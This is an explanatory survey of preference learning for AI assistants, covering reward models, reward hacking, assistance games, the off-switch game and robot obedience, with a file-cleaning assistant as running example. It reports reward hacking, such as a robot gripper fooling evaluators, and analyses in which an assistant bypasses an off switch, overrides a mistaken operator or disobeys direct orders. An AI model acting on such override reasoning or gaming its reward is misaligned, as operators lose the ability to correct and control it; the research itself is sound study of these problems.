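The formula for ranked demonstrations is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating strengths from pairwise comparisons. It is equivalent to the Boltzmann rule with two options, with β usually set to 1 in language-model training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers use it to train reward models. People compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single score, and train the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If they trained only the last layer, this would be logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

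An early demonstration used simulated robots instead of text. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand for the same task, but it produced a less elegant flip.

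A best fit discards information about how much evidence supports it. If 7 of 10 people prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry estimate of the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If 70 of 100 prefer A, the estimate is again 0.85. The standard error for n comparisons is

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where p is the share who prefer A. This gives 0.69 for ten people and 0.22 for a hundred. Starting from a uniform prior on p, there is still about an 11% chance after ten answers that most people prefer B. After a hundred answers, the chance is below 1 in 10,000. A reward model that stores only 0.85 treats the two cases alike.

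The loss can change which response a system prefers. Suppose a third response, C, wins 65 of 100 comparisons with B, which gives an estimated gap of 0.62. A system that uses only best estimates prefers A because of its 7 wins out of 10. A Bayesian system might start with a prior that gaps between responses are usually small, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under a normal approximation, the posterior mean for A falls to 0.29, because ten answers are weak evidence, while C's falls only to 0.53, so the Bayesian system prefers C.

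The formula also shows why comparisons provide little information about options that people almost always reject. A "records" operator values archiving 5 points above deleting, so they choose archiving in 99.3% of direct comparisons. To estimate that gap with a standard error of 0.22, the assistant would need about 3,160 comparisons instead of 100.

Statisticians have methods for putting error bars on these models, but Liu and colleagues explain that the theory mostly concerns a fixed set of items with stable scores. A language model keeps producing new responses that also need scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) criticises earlier work for modelling uncertainty about preferences while learning the reward, then discarding it while training the system to pursue that reward.

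### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A model trained only for reward would end up giving the same top-scoring response every time, even if the reward were perfect. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is τ (tau) times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible result has the form of a Bayesian update:

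new probability of x ∝ original probability of x × exp(r(x) / τ)

The original model acts as the prior and the reward r as the evidence. In practice, training only approximates the resulting posterior distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the short proof and notes that researchers who treat control as a form of inference already knew the result.

One example of the update uses a language model that suggests what to do with a folder and a reward model that has learned the "space" values.

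| | Delete | Archive | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reward model's score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability after fine-tuning, τ = 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Probability after fine-tuning, τ = 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

These are probabilities of actions, not the probability that the operator is a "space" operator, because the calculation takes the scores as given. If the operator is in fact a "records" operator, fine-tuning has more than doubled the chance of the worst action. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they take the reward model for granted and that it is always a proxy. They also cite studies in which pairs of annotators agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty keeps a model fluent and varied, but it doesn't restore the uncertainty about human wishes that was lost in the Bradley-Terry fit.

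Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the same equation so that the reward becomes τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the original one, plus a term that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that DPO inherits the Bradley-Terry assumptions. It also normally produces one fitted model, so the difference between 7 of 10 and 70 of 100 is still lost after training.

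### Optimising an uncertain estimate

A system that searches for the highest score tends to find options whose scores are too high. The table shows how far, on average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value when many options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors.

| Options searched | Standard error 0.69 | Standard error 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.34 |
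| 100 | 1.73 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.71 |

These gains aren't real, a problem researchers call over-optimisation or, when the system finds a way to score highly without doing the task, reward hacking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that if the errors average zero and large ones are rare enough, the average overstatement is at most √(2v ln K), where K is the number of options and v limits the spread of the errors. This limit grows slowly with K. But when a search reacts to earlier scores, the limit holds only if the errors still meet these conditions, with the same v, after each reaction, and a model in training may learn to seek out cases where they don't.

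*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for KL-penalised training, where the outcome moves further from the ideal as the reward model's error grows or the penalty weakens. Strengthening the penalty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, in earlier experiments, an explicit penalty increased the reward given by the learned reward model at the same distance from the original model, but didn't increase the true reward.

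A common defence is to train several reward models and average their scores, since errors that differ between models partly cancel. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, Afrin and Shihab calculate that they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent models. In one of their tests, four models were worth about 1.5. If the errors were equally large, this implies a correlation of about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1.8.

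Their most carefully controlled test used school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and evaluators picked the one they scored highest. Averaging the scores of five evaluators picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the evaluator that had done best on separate data, a difference that could be due to chance. The five together beat the average single evaluator by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated the quality of the chosen answers much less. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 36.7% of the problems, so the group still missed most of the problems that had a correct answer available. The language model had only 360 million parameters and was right about 3% of the time, so these figures may not carry over to large models.

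Agreement between evaluators is weak evidence that they are right. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the evaluators share. If every rater who trained them liked free disk space and none had heard of a legal hold, five reward models would all give deleting the folder a very high score. Finding such an error requires an outside measure of quality, but on open-ended prompts two candidate measures gave rankings with a correlation of −0.21. Afrin and Shihab also report that earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles help more when their members differ before reward-model training begins, but that every member still misses some failures.

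Designers can also lower a score where the models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common ways of doing this from one formula:

cautious reward = −τ × ln E[exp(−r / τ)]

E is the average over the possible rewards. When τ is very large, the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches zero, it gives the worst case. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If the assistant is 95% sure of "space", deleting has a mean value of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−4) = 1.7, which is higher than the value of archiving, 1. With τ = 1, the cautious value of deleting is −1.05, so the assistant archives.

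Bayesian reward models supply the spread that such formulas need. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites 2024 work in which Bayesian reward models reduced over-optimisation when a system picked the best of several responses, and proposes a model that forms a posterior over rewards from a few examples. But a Bayesian network that starts from a flawed set of features has the same blind spots as an ensemble. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) challenges the assumption that keeping a model close to its starting point while training on stored data makes later live training safer, and reports that this caution can make reward hacking worse when the model receives unfamiliar inputs.

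More comparisons won't help if the people making them are fooled. OpenAI's 2017 post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and the reward model fitted their approval correctly. The researchers fixed this case by adding lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

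### Inferred preferences and written rules in the laboratories

In 2017, OpenAI presented learning from comparisons as a way to remove the need for people to write goal functions. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), mostly at DeepMind, proposed a similar programme in which one model would learn what users want while another learned how to achieve it. They assumed that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. Laboratories later applied the method to language models. Liu and colleagues name OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, and Meta's LLaMA 2, published in 2023, as examples.

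This kind of training still involves written instructions, because somebody has to prepare guidelines for the annotators. Korbak and colleagues list these guidelines among the choices that shape the reward. If the guidelines tell annotators to prefer short answers, the reward model will learn that preference regardless of what users would have liked.

Liu and colleagues' survey also covers two newer methods that can rely more on rules. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons, often following written principles. The wording of the principles is fixed, but the model still has to infer how they apply to each case. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program grades the result, for instance by comparing a final answer with the correct one or running tests on code. This program is a hard-coded objective. The system has no reward model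 to exploit, but it can still exploit anything the program fails to check.

OpenAI's post and DeepMind's agenda are the laboratories' own accounts of their aims, but they date from 2017 and 2018, so they can't show how companies divide training between these methods in 2026. The survey explains the methods but doesn't audit any models. These sources support the conclusion that laboratories have inferred preferences from comparisons at scale, but not that today's assistants get their objectives mainly that way.

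### Checking an approximate answer

Designers can check part of an approximate inference without trusting the program that produced it. An untrusted program, perhaps a large neural network, generates candidate objectives. A short piece of trusted code then multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability of the observed choices under that candidate and compares the results. For example, suppose the operator archives a folder and the untrusted program ranks "space" as the better explanation. The trusted code computes 0.1224 for "space" and 0.3637 for the alternative, so it rejects that ranking.

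Designers can treat planning the same way. If a problem has a modest number of states, the untrusted program can supply the best plan under each candidate, along with the value of every state. By a standard theorem, which Ramachandran and Amir use in their algorithm, a plan is optimal exactly when no better action is available in any state, given those values. With 100 states and three actions, the trusted code first confirms that the values fit the plan and then compares at most 300 actions, which is much less work than finding the plan. For a large neural network, designers have no such list of states to check, but ranked demonstrations avoid the need for a plan.

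The scoring code can't detect whether the untrusted program has left out a good candidate. If the program proposes only "space", that candidate gets a posterior of 1 however badly it fits the evidence. Finding a better candidate refutes the result, but failing to find one doesn't confirm it. Sampling has the same weakness, since a sampler may stay near one peak of the posterior for a long time without reaching another.

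Designers can test the program's probabilities on simulated people. They draw an objective from the prior, generate choices from the human model, run the inference and compare its answer with the objective they drew. Among 10,000 simulated operators, half of each kind, about 4,861 will archive their first folder, and about 3,637 of those will be "records" operators. That is 74.8%, so a sound program should report 0.748 for them, and one that reports 0.95 is overconfident. Ramachandran and Amir made this kind of comparison for a problem with 16 states. They plotted the rewards their program sampled beside the rewards that had led a simulated expert to the same behaviour, and the two sets looked very similar.

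Passing this test shows that the program computes what the model implies, but the model may be wrong about people. For example, simulated operators who follow the plain Boltzmann rule will confirm the figure of 0.993 for "space" after one deletion, but that figure is too high for real operators who sometimes click the wrong button.

Tests on samples are also poor at ruling out rare failures. If 10,000 simulations produce no serious error, the error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Useful guarantees can require far more data than designers have. Afrin and Shihab derived a statistical certificate that puts an upper bound on how much quality a system loses by trusting its evaluators. With 80 pairs of answers, the bound was no tighter than the one already set by the scoring scale, and they estimate that a precise version would need about 100,000 pairs.

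Checking a proof gives a stronger guarantee, because a proof covers every case its theorem describes. Once a small trusted program has verified each step, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how they found it. Here the trusted code confirms only the scores of the candidates it receives, and the simulations add statistical evidence about people who behave as the designers assumed. A program that never proposes the legal-hold objective can pass all these checks if the designers also left that objective out of their simulations.

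## Deciding when to ask and when to act

Once the assistant has a probability for each candidate objective, it can act immediately or ask the operator a question first. A question interrupts the operator, so the assistant should ask only if the answer might change what it does and the expected gain outweighs the interruption. It can calculate this gain from numbers it already has.

### What an answer is worth

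Let p be the probability that the operator is a "space" operator. Archiving is worth 1 to both kinds of operator. Deleting is worth 2 to a "space" operator and −4 to the other kind, so its expected value is 2p − 4(1 − p), or 6p − 4. This exceeds 1 when p is above 5/6, so an assistant that can't ask deletes above that threshold and archives below it.

An assistant that asks and gets a truthful answer deletes for a "space" operator and archives for a "records" operator. On average this is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. The value of asking is the difference between that figure and the best the assistant could do without asking:

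- (1 + p) − 1, or simply p, when p is at most 5/6
- (1 + p) − (6p − 4) = 5(1 − p), when p is higher

When the probability of the answer "space" is below 5/6, hearing that answer gains 1, because the assistant deletes a folder it would have archived. When the probability is above 5/6, the answer "records" gains 5, because it prevents a deletion worth −4. Asking is most valuable at 5/6, where archiving and deleting have the same expected value without an answer.

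Suppose an interruption reduces the payoff by 0.1, a tenth of the value of archiving a folder. The assistant then asks whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.98.

| What the operator has done | p | Value of asking | What the assistant does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.500 | 0.50 | Asks |
| Archived one folder | 0.252 | 0.25 | Asks |
| Deleted one folder (10% slips in the model) | 0.944 | 0.28 | Asks |
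| Deleted one folder (no slips in the model) | 0.993 | 0.04 | Deletes |
| Left three folders alone | 0.037 | 0.04 | Archives |

The two deletion rows describe the same click. An assistant that ignores the possibility of a slip is too confident about what the click meant, so it doesn't ask the question that could correct it.

The last row is the legal hold. The operator could have explained the hold, but the assistant doesn't ask because it counts only the benefit of telling "space" from "records", and it is already nearly sure of "records". If the designers had included "hold" with a prior of 1%, a truthful answer after three folders would be worth 0.54, and the assistant would ask.

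Designers have to choose the penalty for asking a question, and if they set it above 0.83, this assistant will never ask. They also have to decide how many folders an answer applies to. The thresholds above are for an answer that applies to only one folder. If it applied to three similar folders, its value at p = 0.993 would triple to 0.11, and the assistant should ask after all.

Mistaken answers make questions less valuable. If the operator gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the assistant should ask only when p lies between 0.43 and 0.96. At p = 0.252 it no longer asks, because even the answer "space" would raise p only to 0.75, at which it would still archive the folder.

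### Choosing the question

Operators can't always describe their own preferences, so the assistant may do better to offer them a choice between actions. To compare such questions, it can calculate how much each answer would reduce its uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a fifty-fifty question. The expected information is

I = H(answer) − Σ P(R) × H(answer | R)

where H is the entropy, −Σ q × log₂ q over the probabilities q of the possible answers. For "Delete or archive?", the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 predicts that a "space" operator picks "delete" with probability 0.731 and a "records" operator with probability 0.007. At even odds, the overall probability of "delete" is 0.369, which gives an entropy of 0.95 bits. Once the kind of operator is known, the average entropy is 0.45 bits. The question therefore yields about 0.50 bits.

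| Question, at p = 0.5 | Information (bits) | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Which kind of operator are you?" (truthful answer) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Delete or leave?" | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| "Delete or archive?" | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| "Delete, archive or leave?" | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| "Archive or leave?" | 0 | 0 |

The assistant learns nothing from asking "Archive or leave?" because both kinds of operator give the same answer. "Delete or leave?" is a better question than "Delete or archive?", even though the assistant never expects to leave the folder alone. A "space" operator sees a bigger difference between deleting and leaving than between deleting and archiving, and so makes fewer mistakes when answering.

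A more informative question isn't always more valuable. At p = 0.05, "Delete or leave?" still yields 0.18 bits, but the answer "delete" would raise p only to 0.72. The assistant would archive the folder whatever the operator said, so the answer has no value. Mindermann and colleagues' system selects questions by how much information they yield, but value is the better measure when the operator's time is scarce.

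### Assistance games

So far the assistant has decided whether to ask, received an answer and acted. In practice it may ask several questions, watch the operator between them and do some of the work in the meantime. An assistance game puts all of this into a single problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human H and a machine M with these parts:

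- S, the possible states of the world
- A_H and A_M, the actions available to the human and the machine
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_M), the probability of each next state
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ, and R(s, a_H, a_M; θ), the reward that both players receive
- P₀(s, θ), the probability of each starting state and reward parameter
- γ, the discount factor

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At every step, both see the state, each choose an action, see each other's action and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected total reward.

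In the file-cleaning game, θ is either "space" or "records", and the machine can delete the files, archive them, leave them alone or ask. R subtracts 0.1 for each question. The rule to ask between 0.1 and 0.98 follows from maximising the expected reward, so nobody has to program it.

Alan Fern and others had earlier proposed a similar model, in which the machine helps a human whose goal is hidden from it, but they treated the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player who also wants the machine to learn. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that this gives the human a reason to behave informatively, which is why the game's original name included the word "cooperative".

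The obvious alternative is to learn the reward first and act on it afterwards. One researcher's retrospective, *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, describes a naive version that people considered, which was to infer a reward function from a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire and others, 2020) compares the two approaches. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as showing that an assistant in an assistance game can satisfy people's preferences better than conventional reward learning can.

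The file-cleaning assistant benefits from being able to learn while it works. Both kinds of operator want old installers deleted, so the assistant can delete those while the operator is in a meeting and ask only about the folder of tax records. A system that must finish learning before it starts work has to ask about tax records even if it never finds any. If it stops learning while it is still unsure, it can act only on a fixed average of the remaining candidates.

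### People who teach

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would if no machine were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that acting this way is often a poor way to teach. Somebody who wants a robot to make coffee should explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, rather than just make a cup as efficiently as possible. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

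In one worked example, a human and a machine make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, in any mixture. The machine watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human working alone would make two staples. But a machine that sees two staples goes on to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a machine that sees one of each makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the human 0.02 on their own items but adds 4.1 to the value of what the machine makes. In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554), whereas a human who ignored the machine would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

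The paper proves that in some games, the human does better by giving something other than an ordinary expert demonstration, even if the machine expects one. Users therefore have a reason to violate designers' assumptions about them.

In the accompanying experiment, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half the available steps, then the robot acted on its own from a new random starting point. Expert demonstrations went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while teaching demonstrations also visited other places with high rewards. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots learned more from the teaching demonstrations and collected more reward afterwards, even though they interpreted both kinds as expert demonstrations.

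The result also depended on how reliable the robot assumed the human to be, and a moderate setting worked best. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, while one that expected perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish between the many rewards that predict the same path. Unlike most users, the simulated teacher knew how the robot would learn.

A human can also teach a robot by doing nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) analyses a cooking game in which the human sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient. Waiting wastes a turn, but picking up any ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot about which recipe the human wants. This works because the robot's policy is to treat waiting as a signal. A robot without that policy might conclude that the human had stopped cooking.

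### Why these games are expensive to solve

When two players each have private information, computing their best joint plan can take time that grows doubly exponentially. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with one decision-maker who can't see the whole state. They also prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's posterior over θ, so neither player has to remember the full history.

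POMDPs are still hard to solve. Because each response changes the posterior, a planner has to consider every possible sequence of actions and responses. With three actions and three responses at each step, ten steps produce about 3.5 billion sequences. The single decision-maker in the equivalent POMDP must also choose what the human would do under every possible θ. With 20 candidates for θ and three human actions, that gives about 3.5 billion combinations at a single step. Malik and colleagues found a faster exact method, which let them solve larger games, but wrote that they were still far from handling the real world.

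The reduction to a POMDP also raises a coordination problem because it assumes that someone can program both players to follow the same plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible. For example, under the best plan in the file-cleaning game, a minute of inactivity might be a signal to delete the folder. If the operator didn't know this plan, the folder could be deleted while they were at lunch.

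In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), Woodward, Finn and Hausman trained two neural networks together to collect objects. Only one network's input showed which class of object was worth +1 instead of −1. The other network, the assistant, learned to help, and when moving carried a penalty it earned more of the joint reward than its partner. But it had learned to work with a network, and a real person might give quite different signals.

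Most practical work therefore assumes a fixed model of the human and looks for the machine's best response to it. This makes planning easier, but the results depend on the model. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward. Machines that modelled this learning improved results for all four kinds of imperfect learner, but those that assumed the person already knew the best option and made only random mistakes could leave people worse off than with no help.

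### An assistant that builds houses

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried a much larger game. A human builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, following a blueprint the assistant can't see. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, while earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals.

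An assistant trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, could easily build a house when it could see the blueprint but failed when the blueprint was hidden. Most of its changes early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best version built 7% of the house. It got that far partly because the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own changes, and they warn that such an assistant might stop the human from working so that it could earn the reward instead.

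AssistanceZero separates working out what the human wants from deciding what to do. It trains a neural network to predict the block at each position in the hidden blueprint and the human's next action. A search program then uses these predictions to simulate possible moves, weighting each move's reward by the probability that the block belongs there. The assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated human's work from 200 block changes to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so most of the computation happens before anyone uses the assistant.

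The researchers compared eight models of human behavior, using 18 recorded building sessions with five people. A model that approximated the Boltzmann rule was the worst at predicting real players. It completed 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real players completed 80%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning, and retrained the assistant with it.

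| Assistant | Block changes by the simulated human | Share of house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating from real players (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

The ratings come from 16 people, each of whom built one house alone and with each of the three assistants, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

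This experiment is good evidence that planning under uncertainty about the goal can help real people, even when the number of possible goals is enormous. But the task has an exact blueprint, and a program can count the errors. The assistant couldn't ask questions in words, so the experiment doesn't test when to interrupt somebody. It also didn't include a system trained on human comparisons, because the researchers thought single moves, such as a step to the left, were too hard to judge.

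Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language models in which each message is an action. One model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant working over many turns would have reason to ask clarifying questions. Fooling the simulated user wouldn't help it, because the judge would see the real task. It could still gain by fooling the judge, so this version would depend on the judge much as current training depends on a reward model.

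### What researchers can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a simpler game with many short rounds. In each round, the human learns what they want and takes an action. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and then both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The human's wishes can change from round to round, but not in response to the assistant's actions.

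The paper measures failure by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players actually get)

Trying every pair of human and assistant policies is impractical, since 20 possible wishes and ten actions for each player give 10³⁰ pairs. The algorithm avoids this search by treating the assistant's policy as a list that assigns one response to each human action. For any wish, the human picks the action whose response gives the highest reward. Adding an entry to the list never hurts, but it helps less as the list grows. Problems with diminishing returns like these have efficient approximate solutions.

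With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, regret grows no faster than roughly T³ᐟ⁴ over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human signal through a series of actions which policy the assistant should adopt, the bound improves to roughly √T. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher α unless two classes of computing problem that most experts think are different are the same.

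A guarantee of 63% of the best reward is weak when some mistakes are disastrous. Adding 4 to the file-cleaning values and dividing by 6 fits them into the range from 0 to 1. Deleting is then worth 1 to a "space" operator and 0 to a "records" operator, and archiving is worth 0.833 to both. Suppose the operator wants space for 60% of folders and records for the rest, and the operator's own actions serve only as signals. The best policies earn an average of 0.933 per folder, and 63.2% of that is 0.590. An assistant that deletes every folder earns 0.600, so it meets the guarantee. On the original scale, that assistant loses an average of 0.4 per folder, while an assistant that archives every folder gains 1.

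The rates also omit large constants. When the human and the assistant have ten actions each, the main term in the slower bound is about 100 × T³ᐟ⁴, even without its logarithmic factor. The average shortfall it allows falls below 0.1 only after about 10¹² rounds. These are worst-case limits, and the paper says their dependence on the number of actions may be too pessimistic. More importantly, the human in the theorem also follows a prescribed algorithm, which changes its policy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. The paper leaves long tasks with a fixed goal, such as building a house, to future work.

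### Proposals as questions

Many assistants learn what people want by suggesting changes for them to accept or reject. Zhu and colleagues treat each suggestion as both an attempt to help and a question. Users will probably reject the proposals that reveal most about how much they mind checking, so an assistant that learns only to get its suggestions accepted would avoid making them. In one example, the most informative proposal has only about a 17% chance of being accepted.

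One planner looks two proposals ahead. For each possible response to the first, it updates its probabilities about the user's preferences and finds the best second proposal. In tests, a simulated user wanted to reach the end of one of four branches within five proposals. When checking carried a high penalty, the planner succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs, compared with 21.5% for one that also updated its probabilities but looked only one proposal ahead. A planner that was given the user's preferences succeeded in 99%. When the penalty was lower, looking further ahead gave no advantage.

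A smaller test had two goals and two proposals. The assistant could propose a goal at once, or first propose an intermediate step that would show which goal the user preferred. The full planner always proposed the intermediate step first and reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of runs. Another planner also looked two proposals ahead but did not account for information from the first response. It never proposed the intermediate step and reached the preferred goal in 55.5% of runs. The difference in value was small, 4.73 compared with 4.54, because the preferred goal was worth 5 and the other was worth 4.

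Planning even two proposals takes a lot of computation, because the work grows in proportion to the number of user types considered and to the square of the number of possible proposals. The four-branch test had 18 possible proposals at each step, which gives 1,296 combinations of proposals and responses for each user type. A document with 10,000 possible edits would give 400 million. Zhu and colleagues expect real applications to need a separate program that narrows down the proposals first. The planner could then never ask about any edit that this program had removed.

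## Keeping the system open to correction

An operator may need to stop the assistant when it hasn't asked for guidance. A system with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival, because it can't achieve that objective once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Advocates of preference inference argue that a system unsure of its operator's wishes has a reason to let the operator switch it off.

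### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this argument in a game with a single decision. A robot is considering an action that would give a human some utility U, which may be negative. The human knows U and the robot doesn't, but the robot's aim is to maximise the human's utility. The robot has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U
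- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0)
- switch itself off (0)

Suppose the file-cleaning assistant gives "space" a probability p of 0.9 and can only delete the folder or leave it alone. Deleting at once is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4. If the assistant waits, a rational "space" operator allows the deletion and a rational "records" operator stops it, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. The assistant therefore gains 0.4 by leaving the switch working.

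Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm. As with the value of asking, the gain comes from information, so it disappears if the switch is unrelated to the operator's wishes. If a faulty cable cut the power at random 10% of the time, leaving the cable in place would be worth 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, so the assistant would do better to bypass it.

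### Operators who make mistakes

If the operator gives the wrong response 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−4) = 1.36. That is less than the 1.4 from acting without waiting, so the assistant overrides the operator and deletes the folder. Setting the two values equal gives a break-even error rate of 2(1 − p)/(2 − p), or about 18% when p is 0.9.

| Probability of "space" | Delete at once | Wait for an operator who never errs | Break-even error rate |
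|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 1.600 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 1.400 | 1.800 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 1.940 | 1.980 | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 1.994 | 1.998 | 0.2% |

As a robot grows more certain of the human's utility U, it tolerates fewer mistakes from the human. If it is completely certain of U, it will defer only to a human who never errs.

The kind of mistake matters too. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a "space" operator allows the deletion with probability 0.881 and a "records" operator with probability 0.018. Waiting is then worth 1.58 at p = 0.9, and the assistant waits, because the operator rarely makes the costly mistake. When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

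Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on U. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

A system can be right to override a person. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Giving a system more uncertainty than the evidence supports makes it defer more, but also makes it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating the uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

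### What obedience costs

People can also give bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and may follow it or do something else. The paper proves that if the robot's model is correct and it acts on its average estimate of the reward, it does at least as well on average as a robot that follows every order, and better if the human sometimes makes mistakes. For example, a records operator who gives orders according to the Boltzmann rule earns 0.71 per folder from an assistant that always obeys. An assistant that has learned the operator's values earns 1 by archiving every folder, but it disobeys 27% of the orders.

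This advantage depends on the robot's model. In simulations with ten true features, robots that lacked some of the features obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the blindly obedient robot. A robot that acts on its estimate can follow an order only if the ordered action is best under at least one candidate objective. In the legal hold example, leaving the folder alone isn't the best action under either candidate, so the assistant would archive it even after a direct order not to.

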